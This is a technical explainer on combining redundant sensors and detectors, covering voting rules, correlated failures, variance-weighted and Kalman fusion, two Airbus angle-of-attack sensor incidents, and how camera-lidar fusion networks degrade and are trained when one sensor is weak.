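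A stricter threshold on the weak detector can make it more useful in a pair. Suppose that with a higher confidence threshold it gives false alarms in only 0.1% of empty scenes but misses 40% of pedestrians. It would be a poor detector on its own, but under the any-of rule the pair would miss 0.4% of pedestrians and give false alarms in 0.2% of empty scenes. In the same set of scenes, the weak detector would catch six pedestrians that the other misses and add about 100 false alarms, or about 17 for each extra pedestrian detected. A builder should therefore choose thresholds for the combination rather than reuse those that suit each detector alone.

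With fixed thresholds and yes-or-no reports, combining two detectors cannot reduce both misses and false alarms. An any-of pair gives at least as many false alarms as either member, and an all-of pair misses at least as many pedestrians as either member. A third detector makes it possible to reduce both kinds of error. If three independent detectors all have the weak detector's error rates, a majority vote misses 2.8% of pedestrians and gives false alarms in 0.7% of empty scenes. An any-of rule would miss only 0.1% of pedestrians but give false alarms in 14.3% of empty scenes.

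Shared failures reduce the benefit of these rules much more than they reduce the drawbacks. If the weak detector misses every pedestrian that the strong one misses, the any-of pair misses 1% of pedestrians instead of 0.1%, but its false-alarm rate stays between 5% and 5.1% no matter how much the two detectors' false alarms overlap.

### When larger panels stop helping

The usual argument for large committees is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. The theorem's assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, include independence, competence (each voter is right more than half the time), a choice between two options, and a majority vote.

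Even when these assumptions hold, adding weak voters improves a panel slowly. Aksu (2026) calculates in the preprint *Odds Law* that about 1,400 independent voters, each right 55% of the time, are enough to reduce the majority's error rate to 0.1%.

Shared causes of failure can stop a vote from improving as members are added. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each member of a panel is wrong on 55% of hard cases and 5% of ordinary ones, which makes 10% overall. Within each kind of case, the members' errors are independent.

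| Members | Majority's error if all failures were independent | Majority's error with shared hard cases | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6.0% | 2.5 |
| 101 | almost 0% | 8.4% | 3.9 |

Five members do slightly better than three, but 101 do worse than either. A large panel gets almost every ordinary case right, but most members tend to be wrong on hard cases, where adding members makes a wrong majority more likely. As the panel grows, its error rate approaches 10%, the share of hard cases, which is no better than one member alone. Aksu proves that, in general, a growing panel's error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances push its members below 50% accuracy.

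The effect of adding members depends on whether they are wrong on more or less than half of the hard cases. If they were wrong on 45% of hard cases instead of 55%, a panel of 101 would be wrong on only 1.6% of all cases, and adding members would eventually remove the remaining errors.

The table's last column uses a common measure of how much correlation weakens a panel. If *n* members have equal error rates and every pair has error correlation *r*, the *effective number of voters* is

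n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For members with equal error rates *p*, a builder can calculate the correlation *r* by subtracting *p*² from the joint failure rate and dividing by *p*(1 − *p*). Two members of this panel fail together on 3.25% of cases, so *r* is (0.0325 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.25. As *n* grows, the effective number of voters approaches 1/*r*, or 4 here. In Aksu's example, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. Real components can have a much higher correlation. For the misses of the camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues tested, a version of the calculation for unequal error rates gives about 0.40. A large panel with that correlation would be worth at most 2.5 independent voters.

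The effective number measures how much the share of correct votes varies from case to case, not how often the majority is wrong. The panel of 101 has an effective number of 3.9 and is wrong on 8.4% of cases, while three independent members would be wrong on 2.8%. A builder can use the measure to judge whether more members are worth adding, but still has to test the vote.

Researchers disagree about how much of Condorcet's conclusion holds when its assumptions fail. Lundberg (2017) reports that it still holds if the average correlation falls to zero as the group grows, and that negative correlation can even help, but that under arbitrary dependence an infinitely large group can still fall short of perfect accuracy. There is little reason to expect the correlation to fall to zero among networks that learn from similar data. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence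 and competence are in tension. The hard cases above show this tension, because the members' errors become independent only after we separate easy cases from hard ones, and in the hard cases the members are no longer competent. They reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible and defend the milder claim that larger groups are more reliable. That claim also needs some assumption about the mixture of cases, since the panel of 101 did worse than the panel of five.

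### Limits that hold without independence

Seldin (2026) proves in the textbook *Machine Learning* that a weighted vote's error rate is at most twice the weighted average error rate of its members, however their failures coincide. This is because members with at least half the total weight must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong. If the vote is wrong on 20% of cases, the weighted average error rate must be at least 10%.

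A majority vote can be wrong more often than its average member. Suppose A and B fail together on 5% of cases, B and C on a different 5%, and A and C on a third 5%. Each component is wrong on 10% of cases, but the majority is wrong on 15%, because whenever one component fails, a second fails with it and the two outvote the third.

The guarantee is too weak to justify a combination, since it allows the vote to be wrong twice as often as its members. Seldin also gives a limit that accounts for shared failures. A weighted vote's error rate is at most four times the average rate at which two members fail together, where the two are drawn at random in proportion to their weights and may be the same member. For a very large panel with the hard cases described above, this limit is 4 × 3.25%, or 13%, while the limit based on average error is 20% and the actual error rate approaches 10%. The limit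 is much looser for small panels. With three independent members that are each wrong 10% of the time, it is 16%, while the vote is wrong on 2.8% of cases.

For yes-or-no questions, the average joint failure rate equals the average error rate minus half the average rate of disagreement. A builder can measure disagreement on unlabelled cases and needs labels only to estimate the individual error rates. However, estimating disagreement precisely takes a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, Seldin expects this method to help only if the number of unlabelled cases is at least the square of the number of labelled ones.

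### A test with traffic signs

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tested several voting rules on three image-recognition networks of unequal accuracy: AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They trained all three on the same images from GTSRB, a public collection with 43 kinds of traffic sign. They split its 12,630 test images in half, using one half to set the voting weights and the other to compare the rules.

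Gao and colleagues based the weights on the danger of each network's errors as well as its accuracy. A serious error, such as mistaking a limit of 20 for a limit of 70, scored 10 points, a minor error scored 1, and a harmless confusion scored 0. Each network's weight was inversely proportional to its average score, which gave AlexNet 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573.

They also tried *soft votes*, in which each network divides its vote among all the signs according to its confidence in each.

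| | Accuracy | Serious errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Soft vote, safety weights | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote did worse than EfficientNetB0 alone, although the formula for independent failures predicts a large gain. If the networks failed independently at these error rates, two or more would be wrong on about 0.3% of images. The vote can be wrong only when at least two networks are, and it was wrong on 2.12% of images. Joint failures were therefore at least seven times as common as the formula predicts. When all three networks disagreed, Gao and colleagues used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate network, which may have made the vote worse.

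Weighting the networks' single answers could not help either, because EfficientNetB0 had more than half of the total weight and the other two could never outvote it. When Gao and colleagues repeated the test with a new split of the images, the weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 both had 98.16% accuracy and the same numbers of serious and minor errors. For the first split, they report 97.13% accuracy for the weighted vote, which does not fit the weights and is probably a misprint for 98.13%.

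On ArTS, a second collection of signs, the weighted vote again matched EfficientNetB0's accuracy of 99.39%. VGG16 alone reached 99.56%, so EfficientNetB0 in effect decided the vote even though it was not the most accurate network.

Soft voting let the weaker networks change the result when EfficientNetB0 was unsure. For example, if EfficientNetB0 gives one sign 55% and another 40%, while both other networks give the second sign 95%, the second sign wins even with the safety weights. The vote made only 17 fewer errors than EfficientNetB0 alone in 6,315 images. It made 12 fewer on the new split, but that split drew on the same pool of images, so it adds only limited support.

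The choice of weights also depended on what the builder wanted to improve. Gao and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o, to propose weights, and it weighted the three networks more equally. The resulting soft vote had the highest accuracy in the first split, 98.50%, but it made 13 serious errors and 42 minor ones, compared with 11 and 24 for the safety weights.

In further tests, Gao and colleagues altered the images to mislead the networks and compared the votes with AlexNet alone. A comparison with the strongest single network would have shown a smaller benefit from voting. Under one strong attack on the GTSRB images, the soft vote with safety weights scored 62.2%, AlexNet 46.9% and VGG16 56.8%. The vote therefore beat AlexNet by about 15 percentage points but VGG16 by only about 5.

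## Combining estimates when one component is worse than the system believes

Vote weights are only as accurate as the measured error rates used to set them. The same problem arises when components report a quantity, such as a distance, because the system needs to know how large each component's errors usually are. Engineers describe this with the *variance*, which is the mean squared error for a sensor whose readings are correct on average. A distance sensor with a variance of 1 square metre is typically off by about 1 metre, and one with a variance of 9 square metres by about 3 metres.

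### Weighting by inverse variance

Suppose two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors. Their variances are *a* and *b*, and the system gives the first a share *w* of the weight and the second the rest. The combined estimate has a variance of

w²a + (1 − w)²b

This is smallest when w = b/(a + b), which makes each sensor's weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance. Engineers call this *inverse-variance weighting*. It reduces the variance to

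ab/(a + b)

Giving lidar three times as much weight as radar is right when radar's variance is three times as large. With variances of 1 and 3, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.75. Gammelli and colleagues show that the combined variance is always below the smaller of the two, so even a noisy second sensor helps a little.

The *Kalman filter* applies the same rule repeatedly as new readings arrive. It first predicts the current value from the last estimate and a model of motion, adding some variance because the model is imperfect. It then combines the prediction with the new measurement. If the prediction has variance P and the measurement has variance R, the measurement's share of the weight, called the *Kalman gain*, is

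K = P/(P + R)

Suppose the filter predicts a distance of 50 metres with a variance of 4, and a sensor with a variance of 1 measures 52. The gain is 0.8, so the new estimate is 51.6 metres, and its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8. The full version tracks several quantities at once. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a car estimates its position, speed and acceleration from lidar, satellite positioning and a motion sensor.

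The new variance depends on P and R but not on the measurement, so it would be 0.8 even if the sensor had read 90 metres. In the basic filter, an engineer sets R in advance. If the sensor later becomes noisier, the filter still gives it the same weight and reports the same variance.

### The cost of a wrong variance

Suppose a system assumes that two distance sensors each have a variance of 1, so it gives them equal weight and reports a variance of 0.5 for the combined estimate. If the second sensor's true variance is 9, the combined estimate has a variance of (1 + 9)/4, or 2.5. That is five times the reported figure and higher than the first sensor's variance of 1.

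| True variance of the second sensor | Reported variance | Actual variance, equal weights | Actual variance, correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The system's reported uncertainty is too low as soon as the second sensor's variance passes 1, but the combined estimate is worse than the first sensor alone only when that variance passes 3. With the correct weights, 9 to 1 in the last row, the second sensor still improves the estimate slightly. An extra sensor can make the estimate worse only when the system has the wrong variance for it, because a system with the right variance could always give the sensor no weight.

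Any part of the car that relies on the understated variance will also underestimate how large the errors are likely to be. Suppose the car keeps a safety margin of two standard deviations (a standard deviation is the square root of the variance), which it calculates as 1.4 metres. If the errors are normally distributed, about 5% should exceed this margin, but with a true variance of 2.5, about 37% do.

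An engineer who doubts a sensor can assume a larger variance for it. Combining the two sensors gives a worse estimate than the first alone when the second sensor's true variance exceeds the first's variance plus twice the variance assumed for the second. Assuming 4 instead of 1 raises this threshold from 3 to 9, so a second sensor with a true variance of 9 does no harm. If its true variance is 1, assuming 4 raises the combined variance from 0.5 to 0.68, a small increase compared with the one from 0.9 to 2.5 in the table's last row.

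When the filter averages many readings, random errors shrink, but a *bias*, which is a constant error in one direction, does not. The bias affects the estimate in proportion to the sensor's weight. If one of two equally weighted sensors reads 2 metres too far, the estimate is 1 metre too far. If the biased sensor had a tenth of the weight, the error would be 0.2 metres. With equal weights, if nothing moves and each sensor takes 100 readings, the system would report a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, but its estimate would still be 1 metre too far.

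Late data can also produce a bias. Gammelli and colleagues describe a radar reading that reaches the filter 30 milliseconds after the radar took it. If the filter treats the reading as current while the car approaches an obstacle at 30 metres per second, the distance is 0.9 metres too long. They recommend using the time of measurement rather than the time of arrival, and adding a sensor's bias to the quantities the filter estimates. The second remedy needs a reference, because a constant 2-metre difference between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong.

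### How a vote hides a weakened member

If three independent voters are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If one voter's error rate rises to 40%, the majority's rises to 8.2%, almost three times as high but still lower than the 10% of either other voter alone. An assessor who checks only whether the majority beats the best single voter would miss the increase.

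The lost margin matters if a second voter also slips to a 40% error rate, because the majority is then wrong on 20.8% of questions, about twice as often as the remaining healthy voter. A system that records individual votes, not just the winning answer, could detect the problem after the first slip, when the other two voters would outvote the weakened one on 33% of questions instead of 9%.

For error rates of 10%, 10% and 40%, the best possible weights give the same result as a plain majority vote, so changing the weights would not recover the lost accuracy. The builder has to repair or replace the weakened component.

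Unequal weights can greatly increase the harm when one component becomes less accurate. Suppose one voter is wrong on 1% of questions and the other two on 10%. The best rule is to follow the first voter alone, which gives an error rate of 1% instead of 1.18% for a majority vote. But if the first voter's error rate rises to 40% and the weights stay the same, the system is wrong on 40% of questions, compared with 8.2% for a majority vote. Following the first voter is the better choice only if its error rate is at 40% for less than about 0.6% of the time.

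### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Many learned components attach a confidence to each answer, and a soft vote weights the answer by that confidence. A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies. In a combination, this is the same fault as an understated variance, because the model gets more influence than its accuracy justifies.

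Suppose model A answers yes with 99% confidence but is right on only 80% of such answers, while model B answers no with 90% confidence and is right on 90%. If their errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a system that uses the stated confidences multiplies odds of 99 to 1 for yes by odds of 1 to 9. It gets 11 to 1 and answers yes with 92% confidence. With the true accuracies, the odds for yes are 4 to 9, so the correct answer is no in 69% of such cases.

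Overconfidence gets worse when models agree. If two models like A both answer yes, their stated figures imply an error in about 1 case in 10,000, but the true error rate is 1 in 17.

A builder can compare a model's confidence with its accuracy on labelled cases and rescale the confidence to match. The correction holds only on average over those cases. Suppose that when a model states 90% confidence, it is right 94% of the time in clear weather and 54% of the time in fog. If one in ten of these answers comes from a foggy scene, the model is right 90% of the time overall and appears calibrated, but it is badly overconfident in fog. Networks that output a distance and its variance need the same check in each condition, because a Kalman filter that uses this variance as its measurement noise R will give the distance too much weight when the variance is too low.

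### When the correlation is unknown

Correct variances are still not enough if the errors are correlated. The average of two estimates with a variance of 1 and an error correlation of *r* has a variance of (1 + r)/2, which rises from 0.5 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Engineers often don't know *r*. Gammelli and colleagues give the examples of sensors mounted on the same body, estimates that reuse the same map, and estimates that already contain each other's data.

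Counting the same evidence more than once can make a system overconfident. Suppose one car sends its estimate of a pedestrian's position to a second car, which can't see the pedestrian and sends the estimate back. If the first car treats the reply as independent evidence, it halves its reported variance. After ten such exchanges, a variance of 1 falls below 0.001, although neither car has made a new measurement.

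*Covariance intersection*, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is a cautious rule for such cases. For a single quantity, it calculates the combined variance P from

1/P = ω/a + (1 − ω)/b

where ω is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. The two estimates receive weights in proportion to ω/a and (1 − ω)/b. Inverse-variance weighting adds 1/a and 1/b in full and so counts any shared information twice. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead, which prevents this whatever the correlation. In the example of the two cars, the variance would stay at 1.

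Covariance intersection loses precision when the errors are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Covariance intersection gives a combined variance of 1, whereas inverse-variance weighting would give 0.5. The paper calls this kind of gap "the price of not knowing the correlation". *State Estimation* (2026) attributes the pessimism to the rule's treating all sources as totally correlated and being unable to use any independent information in them.

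For a single quantity, covariance intersection never gives a variance below the smaller of its two input variances. It is more useful when the components are accurate in different directions. Suppose radar locates a pedestrian with a variance of 1 along the line of sight and 9 across it, and a camera has the opposite pattern. With ω at one half, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. Inverse-variance weighting would give 0.9, which would be correct only if the errors were independent. Although 1.8 is twice as large, it is well below the variance of 9 that each sensor alone has in its weak direction.

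Engineers who know part of the correlation can get a tighter bound on the error. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) notes that the best combination requires every variance and correlation, and that a system without them can use an upper bound for the error instead. The split method assumes the worst case only for the part of each error that may be shared. If two sensors each have a variance of 1, and half of that is certain to be independent, the method gives a bound of 0.75 on the combined variance, compared with 1 when all of the error may be shared.

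None of this corrects a wrong variance. According to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023), the guarantee applies only if neither input's reported uncertainty is too low. If both sensors report a variance of 1 but the second's actual variance is 9, covariance intersection with ω at one half gives a combined variance of 1. The actual combined variance is 2.5 if the errors are independent and 4 if they are fully correlated.

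### Two frozen sensors and a working one

In a 2008 aircraft accident, two faulty sensors that agreed prevailed over a correct third. No learned component was involved, but the fault lay in the same kind of redundancy. According to *Information Sheet I* from BEA, the French accident investigator, an Airbus A320 on a check flight at the end of its lease crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The wings stall, or lose lift, if this angle becomes too large, so the flight computers normally keep it below that limit.

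According to the BEA's final report, as reproduced by the aviation writer Albright, workers rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight without covering the sensors, and water entered two of them. The water froze at cruising altitude, and within about two minutes both sensors had stuck, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These were normal angles for cruising, and because they were nearly identical, the monitoring system gave no warning.

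The crew later slowed the aircraft to test the protections and waited for them to activate, but they never did because the stuck sensors still indicated a safe angle. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the third sensor was working and triggered the stall warning. By then the aircraft was flying at 99 knots and about 2,900 feet, and the recordings ended 62 seconds later.

The sensors were only one cause. The crew had no training for such tests and improvised this one at a low altitude, although the Airbus manual specified about 14,000 feet. When the warning sounded, the aircraft's tail was trimmed fully nose-up, and the crew did not correct this. They also missed a message that indicated the fault without relying on a comparison of the three sensors. The aircraft displayed this message when the weight it calculated from the angle of attack differed from the weight it calculated from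 take-off weight and fuel use.

Two sensors also froze on an Airbus A321 over Spain in 2014. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* explains that the flight computer rejected the correct third reading because it was programmed to treat two similar values as correct. In 2008, the false agreement had disabled the protections, which in detection terms was a miss. This time it activated them, and they pushed the nose down when there was no danger of a stall, which was a false alarm.

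The A321's crew switched off one of the three units that process air data. The computer had already rejected another, so this shut down the protection and let the crew use the autopilot again, according to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. The aircraft landed safely. The European aviation regulator, EASA, later issued a directive, *Navigation*, on replacing angle-of-attack sensors across this family of aircraft. The directive addressed the sensors rather than the rule for comparing them.

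## How fusion networks behave when one sensor is weak, and how they are trained for it

The flight computers in those two incidents compared readings using a rule that engineers could inspect and correct. A network that merges features from several sensors has no such rule, and it is trained mostly on scenes where every sensor worked well. Engineers therefore have to test what happens when one sensor weakens.

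### How a detector merges camera and lidar features

*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that later studies often use as a starting point. The detector passes each sensor's data through its own *encoder*, a network that extracts features. On the nuScenes dataset, the camera encoder turns each image into a 32 by 88 grid of features.

A camera feature has a direction but no distance, so the detector must estimate where it belongs on the ground map. For each feature, the network estimates the probability of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It then places a copy of the feature at each distance along the line of sight, scaled by the probability of that distance. If the network gives 20 metres a probability of 70% and 30 metres a probability of 30%, most of the feature's strength goes to 20 metres. Together, the six cameras produce about two million copies for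 each moment.

The detector divides the ground into square cells, for example 0.4 metres wide, and adds up the camera features in each cell. It flattens the lidar features onto the same grid, so each cell holds a list of camera numbers and a list of lidar numbers. Another network combines these lists with those of neighbouring cells, which compensates for small errors in the distance estimates. The final stage finds the centres of objects on the combined map and estimates each object's size, rotation and speed.

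A weak camera can corrupt the features in this map or put them in the wrong cells. Fog or glare can do both, because it changes the features and can also distort the distance estimates used to place them. A camera that has shifted on its mount puts good features in the wrong cells. To save time, Liu and colleagues calculate the possible positions of every feature in advance, which works only while the calibration stays the same. If the camera turns by one degree, a feature that is 50 metres away moves by two cells.

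The network applies the same learned weights to the camera data whether or not the camera is working. Suppose a simpler detector adds a camera score to a lidar score and reports a pedestrian if the total exceeds 1. In good conditions, a typical pedestrian gets 0.7 from lidar and 0.6 from the camera. If the camera goes dark and its score drops to 0, the total falls to 0.7 and the detector misses the pedestrian. A detector trained on lidar alone would have learned a lower threshold, perhaps 0.5, and would have detected this pedestrian.

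When both sensors work, using them together is clearly better than using either alone. In a short training run, Liu and colleagues' detector scored 57.6 mAP with lidar alone, 33.3 with cameras alone and 66.4 with both. Fusion also helped in the rainy scenes of nuScenes, where a lidar-only detector scored 59.2 and the fused one 69.9. However, a camera-only detector scored about the same in rain (33.7) as in sunshine (32.9), so this rain had hardly weakened the cameras.

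### Why joint training favours one sensor

When engineers train the whole network at once, both encoders learn from a single measure of error, the *loss*. Suppose the final stage adds the two sensors' scores and converts the total into a probability. Each encoder then receives a correction proportional to 1 minus the probability the network gives the right answer. That probability is about 0.5 at the start of training. If the lidar encoder learns quickly and raises it to 0.95, the correction falls from 0.5 to 0.05 for both encoders, even if the camera features are still useless. Because the input that is easier to learn has already lowered the loss, the encoder for the other input stays undertrained.

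Researchers first saw an extra input lower a network's accuracy in work outside driving. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2020), Wang, Tran and Feiszli reported that a network using only the images from a large collection of video clips classified 72.6% of the clips correctly, while one that also used the sound classified 71.4% correctly. They found that networks overfit to images and sound at different rates, so no single training schedule suited both. Giving each input its own loss and weighting the losses improved accuracy.

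In *Modality Competition* (2022), Huang, Lin and colleagues proved that in a simplified network, the inputs compete during joint training and the network learns only some of them. Which ones it learns depends both on how easy each is to learn and on the random numbers from which training starts. In the same year, Peng, Wei and colleagues proposed measuring each input's contribution during training and slowing the training of the encoder whose input contributes most.

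Lidar tends to dominate in 3D detection because it measures position directly. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFUSION*, removed one input at a time from a trained BEVFusion network. Without cameras, its mAP fell from 66.9 to 56.4. Without lidar, it fell to 1.1, although Liu and colleagues' camera-only version had reached 33.3. When Essl and colleagues kept the encoders fixed and retrained only the later stages, with either sensor sometimes missing, the camera-only score rose to 20.0. Undertrained camera features therefore cannot explain all of the drop, because the features contained useful information that the original later stages could use only together with lidar.

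Builders of newer detectors often avoid training all the parts together. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two existing detectors that fuse lidar and radar. Average precision was higher when they kept the trained lidar and radar encoders fixed than when they trained everything from scratch (68.3 versus 65.7 for one detector and 78.6 versus 77.8 for the other). Fixing an encoder can also make results worse. When Liu and colleagues fixed their camera encoder, object detection lost only 0.3 points, but the network's maps of lanes and walkways lost about 10.

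### When an extra sensor makes the result worse

A fused detector can lose accuracy and still beat its best single sensor, so a drop from its score on clean data is not enough to show negative fusion.

In *UP-Fuse*, Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026) compared fused networks with lidar-only versions of the same systems on *panoptic segmentation*, which labels every lidar point with a class and, for things such as cars and pedestrians, with the individual object it belongs to. The score, *panoptic quality*, runs from 0 to 100. They tested three existing systems and their own, UP-Fuse, all trained with the camera input sometimes missing. They then removed the camera completely.

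| System | Trained on lidar alone | Fused, both sensors working | Fused, camera removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

Without the camera, the three existing systems scored 4.2 to 5.0 points lower than their own lidar-only versions, and UP-Fuse scored 1.2 points lower. The lidar-only version of IAL beat every fused network that had lost its camera by at least 3.3 points.

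A camera that still produces images can also make a fusion network less accurate, for example in the dark. Mohan and colleagues retrained the systems on 630 daytime scenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. The three existing systems scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their lidar-only versions, while UP-Fuse scored 0.1 points above its own. The test is small, and four object classes never appear in the night scenes.

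Misalignment caused larger losses. Mohan's research statement *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the panoptic quality of leading systems by 5 to 16 points. It does not describe the tests behind this range, but its other figures match the UP-Fuse experiments. Together, the two sources imply that LCPS lost almost 16 points when the camera's orientation was wrong by 5 degrees, which would put it about 9 points below lidar alone. This was a severe test, since Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, cite a drift of 0.5 to 2 degrees for vehicles in use.

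Park and colleagues used K-Radar, a collection of 58 driving sequences, to test performance in real-world bad weather. They sorted the sequences by how much snow, rain or fog obscured the camera image: 21 were clear, 28 partly obscured and 9 completely obscured. The table gives the average precision for cars in bird's-eye view when they trained all parts together.

| Detector | Camera image | Lidar and radar only | Camera added |
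|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LRF | Clear | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| 3D-LRF | Partly obscured | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| 3D-LRF | Completely obscured | 38.8 | 25.4 |
| L4DR | Clear | 77.0 | 81.5 |
| L4DR | Partly obscured | 78.4 | 77.5 |
| L4DR | Completely obscured | 59.0 | 55.6 |

The camera improved both detectors' results when the image was clear and worsened them when anything obscured it. The harm depended heavily on the detector. When the camera was completely obscured, 3D-LRF lost 13.4 points and L4DR lost 3.4, even though both received the same images.

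A fusion network can perform worse with bad data from a sensor than with no data from it. Essl and colleagues tested BEVFusion on MultiCorrupt, a benchmark that adds simulated faults to nuScenes at three levels of severity. They scored it with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. On a scale of 0 to 100, BEVFusion scored 53.6 with no camera but only 34.5 in the most severe fog. They call this fault "Camera Fog" but do not state whether the lidar data stayed clean, so the camera may not account for the whole difference.

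Lidar can also be the sensor that lowers a fusion network's accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues report that BEVFusion scored 27.2 mAP on nuScenes-C, another benchmark of simulated faults, when lidar lost part of its field of view. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras and so is unaffected by this fault, scored 41.7. BEVFormer is a different detector, but even the camera-only version of BEVFusion reached 33.3 in Liu and colleagues' tests.

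### Training with a sensor missing

*Modality dropout* removes one sensor's data from some training scenes. In those scenes, the network has to find objects with the remaining sensor alone, so that sensor's encoder can't depend on the other sensor to reduce the loss.

Essl and colleagues trained BEVFusion's later stages on every scene three times: with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone. They also changed the merging step to average the camera map and the lidar map instead of placing the two lists side by side. If a sensor is missing, the other sensor's map goes straight to the next stage. The table gives the NDS of the original network and of this version.

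| Test | BEVFusion | With dropout and averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors, clean data | 70.3 | 69.7 |
| Lidar only | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| Cameras only | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Severe fog | 34.5 | 35.7 |
| Severe motion blur | 49.9 | 52.0 |
| Severe loss of lidar beams | 30.5 | 31.9 |

The new version lost almost nothing when the cameras were missing, and it scored only 0.6 points lower on clean data. This may be partly because it depends less on the cameras, which raised its mAP by 2.9 points, from 64.5 to 67.4, compared with 8.8 points in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

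The gains were much smaller for the last three faults, which Essl and colleagues do not describe as part of the training. Averaged over five kinds of fault at three severities, the original network kept 74.9% of its clean score and the new version kept 76.8%. In severe fog, the new version scored about half its score on clean lidar data alone. If the fog affected only the images, switching off the cameras would have nearly doubled the score. Dropout had trained the network to work without a camera, but not to detect when a camera was producing bad images.

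Dropout does not guarantee good results even for the fault it simulates, since the three existing systems in Mohan and colleagues' test also trained with missing cameras. Essl and colleagues' version has the advantage of skipping the merging step when a sensor is absent, but they did not compare it with a network trained on lidar alone, so they can't rule out slight negative fusion.

Narayanan and colleagues also trained their detector, MambaFusion, with a dropout probability of 15%. It kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar, or about 63.8 and 50.4 points out of 74.9. These tests used the same kind of fault as training, and the detector was not compared with a version trained without dropout, so it is unknown how much dropout helped or how it affected accuracy on clean data. On nuScenes-C, the detector scored 46.0 when lidar lost part of its field of view, about 4 points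 less than with no lidar at all. BEVFusion in fog also did worse with a partial failure than with a complete one.

### Gates that reduce a weak sensor's influence

A *gate* multiplies a sensor's features by a number between 0 and 1 before the network merges them. The number can vary across an image, so a gate can suppress the snow-covered part and keep the rest. Its usefulness depends on how the network learns to set that number.

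Mohan and colleagues train UP-Fuse's gate with damaged copies of images. They change the brightness or colours of an image, or black it out, and pass both the original and the copy through the same fixed encoder. At each position, they measure the distance *d* between the two sets of features. A small network learns to predict *d* from the damaged copy alone, because no clean original is available on the road. The gate then multiplies the camera features by

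e^(−d)

If the damage does not change the features, *d* is 0 and the features keep their full strength. They keep 37% of it when *d* is 1 and 5% when *d* is 3. UP-Fuse adds the scaled features to the lidar features, so when the gate closes, the later stages receive the lidar features unchanged.

Adding damaged images to the training lowered panoptic quality on clean data from 79.6 to 78.9 without the gate, but raised it to 80.7 with the gate. The gate also kept the drop in quality after camera failure much smaller than in the other systems.

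UP-Fuse also performed fairly well under a fault that its training did not simulate. None of the damage applied to the training images shifted their contents, yet misaligning the camera by 5 degrees lowered panoptic quality by only 4.4 points, to 76.3. That was still above the score of its lidar-only version, while IAL lost 8.3 points and fell well below its own lidar-only version. The night test is less independent of the training, because Mohan and colleagues had recoloured some training images to match Dark Zurich, a collection that includes night scenes.

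Park and colleagues tried a gate that learned only from the detection loss, and detection performance got worse. L4DR's average precision fell from 78.6 to 76.4. 3D-LRF's fell from 68.3 to 68.0, and its score on a stricter measure that also checks height fell from 39.1 to 33.1. The detection loss shows that the network missed a car, but not which patch of the image caused the miss.

Park and colleagues' remedy, RAF, trains the gate separately to judge reliability. People label whole images as clear, partly obscured or completely obscured. From the clear and completely obscured images, the network learns to compare camera features with lidar-radar features at the same place, giving high similarity for clear images and low similarity for obscured ones. It then applies this comparison to all the images, including the partly obscured ones, and uses the similarities as training targets for the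 gate. On the road, the gate needs only the camera features. A region with a reliability of zero keeps 20% of its strength, though removing it completely worked about as well.

With this gate, 3D-LRF scored 38.4 instead of 25.4 when the image was completely obscured, almost the same as with no camera. L4DR scored exactly the same as it did without one. On partly obscured images, where the camera had made detection worse without the gate, both detectors did better with the camera than without it, by 1.5 and 3.7 points. On clear images, 3D-LRF gained 2.4 points and L4DR lost 1.1 compared with training everything together. The training data contained images obscured in the same ways, so these results do not show how the gate would respond to an unfamiliar fault, such as a cracked lens.

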